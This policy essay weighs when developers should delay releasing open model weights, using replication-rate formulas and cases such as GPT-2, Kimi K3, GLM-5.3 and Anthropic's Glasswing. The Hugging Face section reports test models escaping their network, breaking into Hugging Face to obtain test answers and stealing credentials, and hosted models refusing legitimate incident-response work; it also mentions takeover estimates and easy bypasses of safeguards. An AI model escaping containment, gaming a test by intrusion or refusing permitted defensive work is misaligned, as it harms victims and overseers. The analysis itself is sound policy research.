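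The Chinese government has so far let developers publish model weights, but it now has a convenient way to stop them. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt it to do so, because identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to organise online in China, with or without AI. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to. The commerce ministry gave a similar reason for its draft, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. If Beijing acts on that worry, publication will slow most for models with the hacking skills that also worry cautious developers elsewhere, while general models will continue to appear every few months.

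A single government decision can stop all companies from publishing at once, unlike separate company decisions. If releases are equally likely to continue at λ = 3 or stop entirely, the average gain from waiting stays positive for delays of up to 14 months, compared with 6.7 months when each matching model separately has an even chance of publication. The possibility that nobody else publishes deserves more weight than its probability alone suggests, because the developer's own release would then affect the public for much longer.

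But fourteen months is too long, because Beijing cannot stop American developers from publishing. If they and others would still publish a comparable model after a year on average, the break-even delay is 6.8 months. It might be even shorter, because Amazon's Ergo was only about six months behind the closed frontier on Raschka's general index. *Open Weight Durability* also suggests that chip makers such as NVIDIA have a lasting reason to publish models, since people need chips to run them. A Chinese clampdown would probably add only a few months to the useful delay.

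### How a developer can speed up its rivals

The replication rate depends partly on the developer's own actions, because publishing a model gives other companies something to study and build on. Supporters of open weights consider this one of the main benefits. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) describes how open-source software gave generations of engineers a shared foundation of knowledge, and Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports the argument that openness speeds up the development of all AI systems. Lawfare notes that in June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen.

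If the supporters are right, releasing one model helps others match the next one sooner. The formula covers a single model, so it leaves out this effect. Suppose a release cuts the expected lag for the developer's next model from ten months to six. The break-even delay for that model then falls from 7.6 months to 5.5, and the gain from a two-month study falls from 1.61 to 0.95. The true effect is probably smaller for companies that train large models from scratch, because they can't tell from the weights alone how the developer made them. It may be larger for teams that mostly fine-tune other people's models.

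Hosted access can shorten the lag for the same model, because rivals can use its answers for distillation. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes distillation as a technique that every major lab uses, and reports that the companies behind the July letter rejected the charge that Moonshot had based Kimi on stolen material. If hosting shortens the lag from ten months to six, the developer loses as much waiting time as in the previous example. It may still prefer to host, because its users benefit in the meantime and it learns from how they use the model. But it should base λ on the access it gives, and expect a longer lead for a model that only a few partners can query.

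How much longer is hard to say. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but an open model came close to it at building exploits about five months later. Rivals may not need a model's answers to catch up if they know what it can do. AsiaOne reports that Mythos prompted Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions, so the announcement alone may have shortened Anthropic's lead. A developer could avoid this by keeping its model secret, but then defenders would get no warning.

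Rivals respond to restrictions too. Lawfare regards Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, one day after the United States restricted Anthropic's models, as a deliberate response, and says the same of a Japanese laboratory that advertised its model as free of export-control risk. Nobody can train a leading model in a day, so the restriction at most affected when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. If a rival already has a finished but unreleased model, a developer estimating λ has reason to expect a match sooner than the average lag implies.

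Forecasts can also change the rate. Suppose that three companies would each publish a comparable model at a rate of one a year, so λ = 3 for a fourth company deciding whether to wait. If two of the three would publish only because they expect others to, the forecast that "someone will publish anyway" causes two-thirds of the risk. Without that forecast, λ would be 1 and the break-even delay would be 8.3 months instead of 4.2. The fourth company cannot lower λ to 1 just by waiting, and it would be foolish to assume that the others will hold back. But it can say publicly how long it will wait and what would make it stop waiting, which gives the two reluctant companies some reason to revise their forecasts. It should also ask whether its own estimate of λ is based on evidence about what rivals are building or only on industry talk about them.

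## Count what waiting costs and whom it delays

In the running example, publishing a safe model brings a benefit of 10 a year on top of what people already get from hosted access. A developer that waits gives up this benefit, and the longest worthwhile delay depends heavily on how large the benefit is. If rivals take four months on average, raising the benefit from 10 to 15 cuts that delay from 4.2 months to 2.1. A developer should therefore estimate the benefit as carefully as the harm. It should also ask who goes without the model, because a delay that stops criminals is worth more than one that mostly holds up the people defending against them.

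### What hosted access leaves out

A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patient records on site, adapt the model to its own forms and use the same version for years. It may also save money. Commey reports Meta's claim that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B themselves for about half the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open weights also help competition, since several companies can host the same model, and a start-up can build on it without fearing that the developer will raise the price or close its account. Microsoft's industry letter emphasizes these benefits, but many of its signatories sell chips, hosting or software for open models, so they would gain from more releases even if the public did not.

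Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds speed and reliability to the benefits of open weights. An electric car or a rescue drone can't wait for a distant server to reply, and it has to keep working when the connection fails. This is a good reason to publish small models. But no drone can carry the hardware to run Kimi K3, so withholding a model of that size does a drone maker little harm until somebody produces a much smaller version.

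Withholding the weights also keeps safety researchers outside the company from retraining the model, removing its refusals and recording what happens inside it as it works. A developer could give selected researchers this access without publishing the weights, but it would then be choosing who may check its work.

How much any of these people lose depends on how much better the withheld model is, for their purpose, than the best alternative they already have. If a hospital is happy with the notes it gets from an open model it downloaded in June, it loses little by waiting four months for a better one.

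### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights found their best example in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out its own actions. This one got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The security team had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

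The team first sent the log to hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Brookings quotes a later post in which Hugging Face named Claude Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

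In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face and whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. In its own disclosure, the company is more restrained. It advises defenders to have a self-hosted model tested and ready before an attack, and says that the episode is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

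Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which it had been testing for hacking ability with their refusals turned down. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test network, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. So we can learn very little from the intrusion about how quickly criminals can find a substitute for a withheld model, and publishing weights would not have prevented the attack.

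The case shows that a defender can badly need a model it controls, but not that developers should publish stronger ones. GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month and was good enough for the job. If Z.ai had held it back until August, Hugging Face could have tried DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was already available. The delay would have hurt Hugging Face only to the extent that V4-Pro was worse than GLM-5.2 at this task, and nobody has measured that difference.

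Developers can also fix some of the problem without publishing anything. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Commey suggests an emergency mode for responders whose identity the provider has checked, or a self-hosted copy that the developer never releases to the public. These arrangements help only if they exist before an attack, and Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme after it was attacked. A hosted emergency mode would still require the victim to send its stolen credentials to another company.

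This is one incident with no comparison case. Commey points out that we don't know how often hosted models refuse defensive work, how long it takes to get an exemption, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Hugging Face also has engineers and hardware that most victims lack. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be enough for smaller organisations, which is probably the more important question for them.

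### Who finds a substitute first

Commey's mathematical model gives each group its own substitute rate, the chance per year of getting a good enough model by any route. This rate covers publication by rivals and, unlike the replication rate, private routes such as theft. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year, so they wait about 13 months on average. Ordinary defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months.

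Restriction favours whichever group finds substitutes faster. At these rates, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the weights raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender, so publication helps the defender more if the model is equally useful to both.

But defenders could find substitutes faster than attackers. Commey gives a counterexample in which attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders a rate of 1.5. After a year of restriction, 18% of attackers and 78% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights would then increase access by 82 percentage points among attackers and 22 among defenders, or about 3.7 times as much for attackers. Rates like these are plausible if providers quickly give vetted defenders what they need and are good at keeping attackers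 out, so this argument for publishing is weaker when a developer runs trusted access well.

Attackers may also gain more from publication because the model is more useful to them. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Publication still adds slightly more to attackers (0.68) than to defenders (0.61) after a year.

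Fast replication makes all these differences smaller. Many substitutes will be rivals' open-weight models, which reach attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey leaves this out by treating the two groups' waits as independent. Suppose rivals publish at a rate of 2 a year, and attackers also gain access by other routes, such as theft, at a rate of 0.5 a year. Defenders then wait 6 months on average and attackers 4.8 months, so restriction gives attackers a head start of little more than a month. A volunteer who can't afford to run the rival's model will wait longer, but probably couldn't run the withheld model either.

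### When release beats control

The faster attackers find substitutes, the less harm restriction prevents. Commey uses this to derive a threshold. Suppose that attackers with permanent access would do harm worth 10. If they could never find a substitute, release would be worse than controlled access by 6, after counting its benefits and every kind of harm. If they already had one, control would prevent none of the 10, and release would be better by 4. Somewhere in between, the two policies are equally good:

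threshold rate = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is 6/10, the disadvantage of release as a share of the attackers' harm, and ρ is the discount rate, which Commey sets at 0.35. The threshold is 0.525 a year, so release is better if attackers would find a substitute in less than about 23 months on average. If the disadvantage were 9 instead of 6, release would be better only if they would find one in less than four months.

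With a disadvantage of 11, there is no threshold. Control is better however fast attackers are, because even those who already have the capability offset only 10 of the 11. This can happen when opportunistic criminals would do a great deal of damage with a public model. If the benefits of publication are large enough, release is better even when attackers have no substitute at all. So even when attackers will get the capability anyway, that alone doesn't settle whether to release the model.

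Commey then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the two substitute rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. In the baseline, the safeguards on open weights stop no well-resourced attackers but deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, and they make the model 13% less useful for defence.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
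|---|---|
| Open weights at once, with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights at once, minimally restricted | 6.8% |

The 43.6% is the share of combinations in which publishing at once with safeguards is best, not the probability that a developer should do so. Commey chose the combinations to illustrate how the policies compare, and nobody has measured most of the inputs. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widens them. With the wider ranges, it is almost level with safeguarded open weights, at 33.4%. An analyst can therefore quadruple the apparent support for control by choosing different ranges.

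In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring more than four times as much general benefit each year as controlled access. The combinations change the size of that gap but never reverse it, which helps explain why the best policy ends in publication more than four-fifths of the time. Someone who thinks hosted access already provides most of the benefit should put little weight on that result.

Some inputs change the ranking more than others. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. As the benefits of openness rise from their lowest quarter to their highest, that share falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. Speeding up the attackers' search for substitutes only halves it, from 25.3% to 12.9%. How many ordinary criminals would use the public weights, and how much honest users would gain, seem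 to matter more than the disputed question of whether China or a ransomware gang will get a model anyway.

### Deaths against safety research

The harm from biological weapons is larger, and people disagree more about what is lost by waiting. In the 2025 post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, considers models that can significantly help amateurs make such weapons. He estimates that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with keeping the models closed behind good safeguards.

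Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic as lethal as COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of one by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points or deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain.

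*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, allows a rough check of Greenblatt's figure. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 1.2-percentage-point increase is consistent with Greenblatt's figure if such epidemics would kill about 8 million people on average, but far below it if most would kill only a few hundred thousand.

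However, the survey covered capable models in general, not the extra risk from open weights. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts expected the risk to fall back close to the baseline if leading models had closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and if major economies also made DNA companies screen their customers and orders. That estimate is for all the measures together, so we can't tell from it how much closed weights would achieve alone.

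Despite the expected deaths, Greenblatt thinks publishing models at this level would probably do more good than harm. He is much more worried about later AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected share of humanity killed, by takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20%. Open weights would help researchers outside the big companies work on preventing a takeover, and would make the public more aware of what AI can do.

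Whether a release would save lives overall depends heavily on those beliefs. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion. If a release reduced that toll by 0.01%, it would save 160,000 lives on average, more than the 100,000 that would be lost through a year of availability. Someone who expected AI to kill 0.01% of humanity, or 800,000 people, would need the release to reduce that toll by an eighth for the lives saved to equal the lives lost.

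Nobody can measure a 0.01% effect on takeover risk, or even be sure that it is a reduction. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could also increase the risk by helping outsiders make AI more capable. The same reasoning could justify almost any deadly policy that someone claimed had a tiny effect on human survival. That is a good reason to look for ways to get the research without the deaths. Greenblatt says that open weights would have substantially smaller benefits if companies gave safety researchers better access. He also declines to campaign for such releases, and says that a company making one on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

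A reader of the post objected that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and had worked with much smaller ones, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. If that is typical, a developer could publish a small model and withhold the large one without hindering research much. Fewer customers would also mind if the developer removed biology from the small model's training data. One reply was that researchers do use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and will move on to somewhat bigger ones. Both may be right, but a 70-billion-parameter model is only a fortieth the size of Kimi K3.

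Greenblatt's conclusion holds only for a certain range of ability. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or can copy themselves to new machines and keep running. He is less certain about models that significantly accelerate research into new biological weapons, but thinks publishing those would probably be bad too. He might favour publishing even highly capable models if researchers had largely solved the problem of misaligned AI.

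Those limits matter because the post is from 2025. The models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test network and used accounts on outside services as a relay and for storage. That is part of what a model would have to do to copy itself, although OpenAI does not report that these models did so. A developer with a model that capable can't rely on Greenblatt's favourable verdict on weaker ones.

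### Whether withholding can be undone

Some supporters of open weights doubt that withholding weights now and publishing them later would lose little except time. Brookings warns that a handful of closed providers could gain too much power and shape regulation to keep newcomers out. If that happened, publishing the weights two years later would not reverse the regulation or revive the companies that had failed.

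Commey allows for lasting losses from controlled access, including political capture, a break-in at the provider or a failure that hits all its customers at once. The baseline sets these losses at zero but assigns safeguarded open weights a loss of 0.38 because they can't be recalled. Control is the best option in 25.8% of combinations when the provider's losses are in the lowest quarter of their range, but in only 12.7% when they are in the highest quarter. Treating irreversibility as a problem only for publication therefore biases the comparison towards withholding.

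Dependence on one provider has already caused trouble. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the order covered even the company's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Customers had lost the model for less than three weeks and could still use weaker Claude models. The loss of access was quite reversible, although customers couldn't recover the lost time.

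It is harder to say whether users who build on a rival's model will ever come back. They accumulate fine-tuned versions, software and habits that suit the model they chose. Brookings fears that restrictive American rules would hand leadership in open models to other countries. It also expects people everywhere to adopt the best model wherever it comes from, which suggests they would switch again when a better one appeared. Hugging Face switched from hosted models to GLM-5.2 during an emergency, but a company that has spent a year fine-tuning would probably take longer.

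Even if those users never return, the public may have lost very little. If the users are just as well off with the rival's model, the loss falls on the developer and should not count in a calculation made on the public's behalf. The loss should count if the rival's model is worse, less safe or controlled by a government that might exploit it.

The length and reach of the delay matter as well. One company that waits four months can hardly entrench anybody, but a law that kept every capable model closed for ten years might. A short delay risks turning into something like that long closure, because a developer that sells hosted access earns money from withholding its weights whether or not doing so makes anyone safer. As Commey notes, such a developer may want more restriction than is good for society, while a company that hopes to make its model an industry standard may publish too readily.

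### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Economists have studied this problem in climate and pollution policy. If a government requires power stations to install equipment that removes pollution from their smoke, and the pollution later proves harmless, nobody can recover the money. That risk is a reason to wait. But pollution builds up during the wait and cannot be removed quickly if it proves harmful, which is a reason to act now.

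*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) considers a policy that costs $2 billion and would prevent damage expected to be worth $2.5 billion. An ordinary comparison of these figures favours adopting it at once, but the government can also wait ten years to learn how harmful the pollution is. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs and causes $1.243 billion of additional damage, so it is better by $87 million. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now. Part of this change arises because longer-lasting pollution also does more harm in total.

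Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between avoiding permanent damage and avoiding wasted investment. An earlier Kolstad model, which Pindyck (1998) summarises in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, includes both risks. If the policy has no unrecoverable costs, a society that expects to learn faster should pollute less at first. If some costs are unrecoverable, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution.

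Lasting damage doesn't guarantee a case for caution even when it is the only irreversibility in the model. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that the simplest model of global warming fails to meet the known conditions under which the prospect of learning justifies stricter policy now. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most of the values they tried, a government that expected better information should cut emissions less today than one that expected none.

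Like cutting pollution, withholding weights prevents a lasting harm but may also cause lasting losses. These results therefore don't settle whether withholding is better in general, and a developer has to compare the harm prevented with the losses caused. In the two-period example, waiting to learn the truth is worth 8 and releasing now is worth 4. If waiting also caused an average lasting loss of 4, the two choices would be equally good, and with a larger loss, releasing now would be better.

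The average loss would reach 4 if waiting permanently destroyed half of the benefit that a safe model could bring in the second period, or if it carried a one in fifteen chance of a loss of 60, as large as the harm from publishing a dangerous model in that example. A delay of a few months by one company seems very unlikely to do either. A long industry-wide ban plausibly could, especially if it left a few companies in control of a technology that everyone needed.

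Making a restriction temporary reduces this problem. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad finds that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. Withholding weights temporarily likewise gives users less time to become dependent on a few providers, and the developer can still refuse to publish the weights if it finds that the model is dangerous.

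## Decide what the delay is for and when it ends

A temporary restriction on model weights needs a defined end point. While it lasts, the developer can run tests that might change its decision, and defenders can set up protections before the capability spreads. If neither happens, the developer loses part of its lead and then publishes the same model to a public that is no better prepared.

### Turn the delay into tasks

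Before work starts, the developer should write down what task the delay is for, who is responsible for it, the date it is due, and which results would count for and against release. "More time for safety" is too vague to be a task, because nobody can tell when it is finished. Criteria need to be set in advance because afterwards it is easy to read almost any result as support for what one already wanted to do.

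Here is a plan for an invented model that is good at hacking, with days counted from the end of training.

| Task | Due | Result in favour of release | Result against release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers remove the refusals and have the model attack a simulated office network | Day 25 | It gets no further than the best open-weight model | It takes over the network in at least half of its attempts |
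| Biosecurity experts test how much the same version helps novices | Day 45 | Novices do no better than with models already public | Novices do clearly better |
| Maintainers of 50 widely used programs search for flaws with the model and fix them | Day 100 | Most users have installed fixes for 80% of the serious flaws | Fewer than half of the serious flaws have a fix |

Some results will fall between the last two columns. For example, the model might take over the network in a quarter of its attempts. The plan should cover these results too, perhaps with one more three-week round of tests, after which the developer decides based on what it knows by then.

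The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus tests every release candidate by hand, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The test report and a recommendation from the team's safety and security lead inform the decision whether to release it. For malicious uses, the team also tests copies that don't refuse requests, because refusals could hide what the model can do. Outside evaluators also get early access. A security company tests hacking, a federal laboratory tests knowledge of chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the defence ministry's cyber campus assesses the overall risk.

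It also helps to decide in advance which test matters most. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests that Irregular ran for the company Reflection on its model Beam. Beam succeeded at 43% to 60% of individual hacking tasks, depending on the category, but completed no realistic attack from start to finish. Reflection considered these results consistent with its rating of Beam's cyber risk as limited, which seems reasonable. But a company that wanted to delay Beam could have cited the 60% success rate as its justification.

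A test that finds a danger usually tells the developer more than a test that finds none. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) asks how anyone can know when a release is too risky if evaluations are better at raising alarms than at giving assurance. It quotes Anthropic's warning that clearly ruling out the next level of capability may soon be difficult or impossible. A developer that waits for proof of harmlessness may therefore wait for ever. The results it accepts as grounds for release should be ones that a test can produce.

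Many useful tests take only weeks. UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after Moonshot opened hosted access. CAISI finished its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 after 22 days, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Reflection paid for 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming (trying to make a model do harmful things), which ten people could complete in under four weeks. A June 2026 US executive order set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release, Aspen Digital reports. A developer that wants six months for hacking tests should explain why they take that long. If its main doubt can be resolved only through use, more private testing doesn't justify a delay.

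### Will defenders be ready in time?

Protection usually takes longer than testing, because it depends on people the developer doesn't control. A defender-first window resembles the grace period in software security, in which someone who has found a flaw tells the vendor privately and waits before telling everyone else. Commey draws this comparison and derives the chance that such a window does its job. The selected defenders have to deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model, and also before the public release. The chance that they manage both is

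μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In this formula, μ is the deployment rate, so defenders take 1/μ years on average to deploy. The window lasts τ years, and λ is the attackers' substitute rate, which will usually be higher than the replication rate.

The fraction on the left is the chance that the defenders finish first. The bracket on the right is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

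Suppose that defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), attackers need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts a year. The chance of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.11. It would still be about 0.11 if the window never closed. Lengthening the window adds almost nothing because the attackers are so much faster.

If defenders instead need just under five months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline), attackers need four months (λ = 3), and the window lasts half a year, the chance is 2.5/5.5 × (1 − e^(−2.75)), or 0.43. This window is almost four times as likely to work as the previous one, though it is half as long.

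Changing one or two numbers in the half-year example shows where a developer should put its effort.

| Change to the half-year example | Chance that defenders are ready in time |
|---|---|
| No change | 43% |
| The window lasts a full year | 45% |
| Attackers take eight months instead of four | 54% |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 61% |
| Defenders work twice as fast and the window lasts three months | 54% |

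Doubling the window adds 2 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed adds 18. If paying for more engineers makes defenders twice as fast, the developer can halve the window and still do better than before.

The formula is optimistic in some ways. It treats deployment as one step that could finish at any moment, but somebody has to write a fix before anyone can install it. Splitting the same average wait of 4.8 months into two equal steps lowers the chance in the half-year example from 43% to 35%. Commey also leaves out fixes that don't work and recipients who leak the model. The formula describes one typical deployment, so it does not cover software whose maintainers never got access. It is pessimistic in another way, because it omits defenders outside the selected group who find a substitute by themselves.

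In the baseline of Commey's full model, the best window is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit. The model also counts benefits of waiting other than the head start, such as postponing the losses from irreversibility. When the head start is the only benefit and every day of waiting has a downside, the best window shrinks towards zero as attackers get faster.

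### What defenders fixed with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview offers some real numbers for the deployment rate. It was a case of limited hosted access, so there was no date for public weights. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies and other trusted defenders search for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Partner companies checked their own software, and the project also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic published these figures for the open-source scans on 22 May 2026, 45 days after announcing the model.

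| Stage | Flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,587 |
| Reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up with the fixes. Aspen Digital concludes that confirming and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, is now the bottleneck. It also notes that Anthropic did not release the underlying data.

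The figures allow a rough estimate of μ, the deployment rate. If we count from the day of the announcement for all 1,587 confirmed flaws, 75 patches in 45 days is a rate of about 0.4 a year. If we count from when maintainers heard of each flaw, and guess that they had known about the 530 flaws reported to them for three weeks on average, the rate is about 2.7 a year. With λ = 3 and a half-year window, the chance of being ready in time is roughly 10% at the lower rate and 44% at the higher one.

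Most of that difference comes from the time between opening the window and telling a maintainer about a confirmed flaw. Having more people check the model's findings would shorten that time. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine previously unknown flaws. But faster reporting would bring only part of the gain, because the maintainers were already overloaded. A developer planning a window should therefore pay for people to write and test fixes as well as for access to the model.

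A patch protects nobody until users install it. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days. Meanwhile, the average time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen below one day. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version. If the developer withholds the weights for six months, a fix that comes out in the last month will leave many users exposed on the day the weights are released. The developer should count installations on important systems, which are harder to count than patches but a better measure of how many users are protected.

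In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house meant to check and rank flaws found with AI and pass them to the organisations that need to act. That addresses the right bottleneck, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws, so Gold Eagle doesn't yet justify raising an estimate of μ.

Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that Glasswing had given defenders a head start, and cited more than 10,000 flaws that defenders had found. That number measures discovery, but a claim about a head start should rest on fixes that users installed before Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The 75 patches are an early count and must have grown. Anthropic could not choose the release date, and the release ended much of the head start, however many flaws were still unfixed.

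### Four releases that came late

Developers have delayed open weights for stated reasons of safety and as an ordinary part of a product launch.

| Model | Reason for the gap | Length | What came of it | What others did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version (2019) | Fear of spam and offensive text | 264 days | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | Outsiders published a model of the same size |
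| gpt-oss (2025) | More safety tests | 25 days | OpenAI judged it no more dangerous than public models | Moonshot released Kimi K2 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Apparently routine | 11 days | Two government institutes published test results | The institutes did their testing |
| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Safety evaluation and hardening | 14 days | Z.ai published the weights on schedule | OpenAI's president warned about such models |

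OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model, publishing smaller versions instead. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* lists the fears that GPT-2 would fill the internet with spam or produce racist text. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI no longer controlled whether the public had a model that large. OpenAI published the full model in November. Releasing by size still let OpenAI see what people did with real copies of the smaller versions before it published the largest, which private tests could not have shown.

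The delay to gpt-oss was much shorter and came with a useful test, in which OpenAI trained the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. But when Sam Altman announced the delay on 11 July 2025, he named no particular test and said OpenAI was not yet sure how long it would take. According to Gizmodo, some people guessed that OpenAI was afraid of being outshone by Kimi K2, which Moonshot released the same day, while others had heard of a technical fault. OpenAI confirmed neither story and published the weights on 5 August. If Altman had named the test and a date, outsiders could have checked whether the delay served its purpose.

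Records of releases can miss a delay altogether. Commey lists no gap between announcement and weights for gpt-oss, because the count starts at the launch rather than at Altman's earlier announcement. Commey also lists no gap for Llama 3.1, while RedMonk counts 96 days, presumably from an earlier announcement by Meta. To avoid this confusion, Commey suggests recording when a developer announces a model, opens hosted access, and publishes the weights, and when particular groups can actually use them.

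Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, so Moonshot had a preliminary independent result four days before it took the step it could not undo. Nobody outside the company knows whether a worse result would have stopped the release. RedMonk finds that Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, and thinks delays are now much more likely to be for commercial reasons than for safety.

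### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it wrote that the model's skills could help defenders but also created clear risks, and that "we are therefore taking a staged approach to release" (quoted by traeai). Selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai also wrote, "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch" (quoted by noze). Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement.

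A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights. But Z.ai's two-week delay was also the usual gap for Chinese models. If Z.ai would have waited that long anyway, the safety work may not have delayed the release at all. The work could still be worthwhile, since testing during an ordinary gap doesn't make users wait longer, but the length of the delay is weak evidence of how much Z.ai was willing to give up for safety.

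Z.ai's delay had a named purpose, outside partners and an end date, which the company kept. But the plan lacked a published result that could have counted against release. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that the model's hacking skills developed faster than the company had expected, and reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. It reports no findings from the two weeks of evaluation, so a reader can't tell whether the partners found anything or what finding would have led Z.ai to withhold the weights.

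There is little sign that two weeks of hardening made the downloaded model much safer. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these measures, only the trained refusals come with the weights, and Fasano and colleagues usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques.

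Two weeks was also too short to repair what the models had found. Z.ai runs a public register of flaws discovered with its GLM models. On 18 August, ten days before the release, noze counted 2,436 findings, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53. The other 98% were under embargo, with their details not yet public. Some maintainers may have been working on fixes privately, so the embargoed findings were not necessarily all unrepaired. But 1,097 of the findings were serious, and they affected 269 open-source projects. If the maintainers were as busy as those in Glasswing, many of those flaws were probably still open when anyone could download a model that could find them again.

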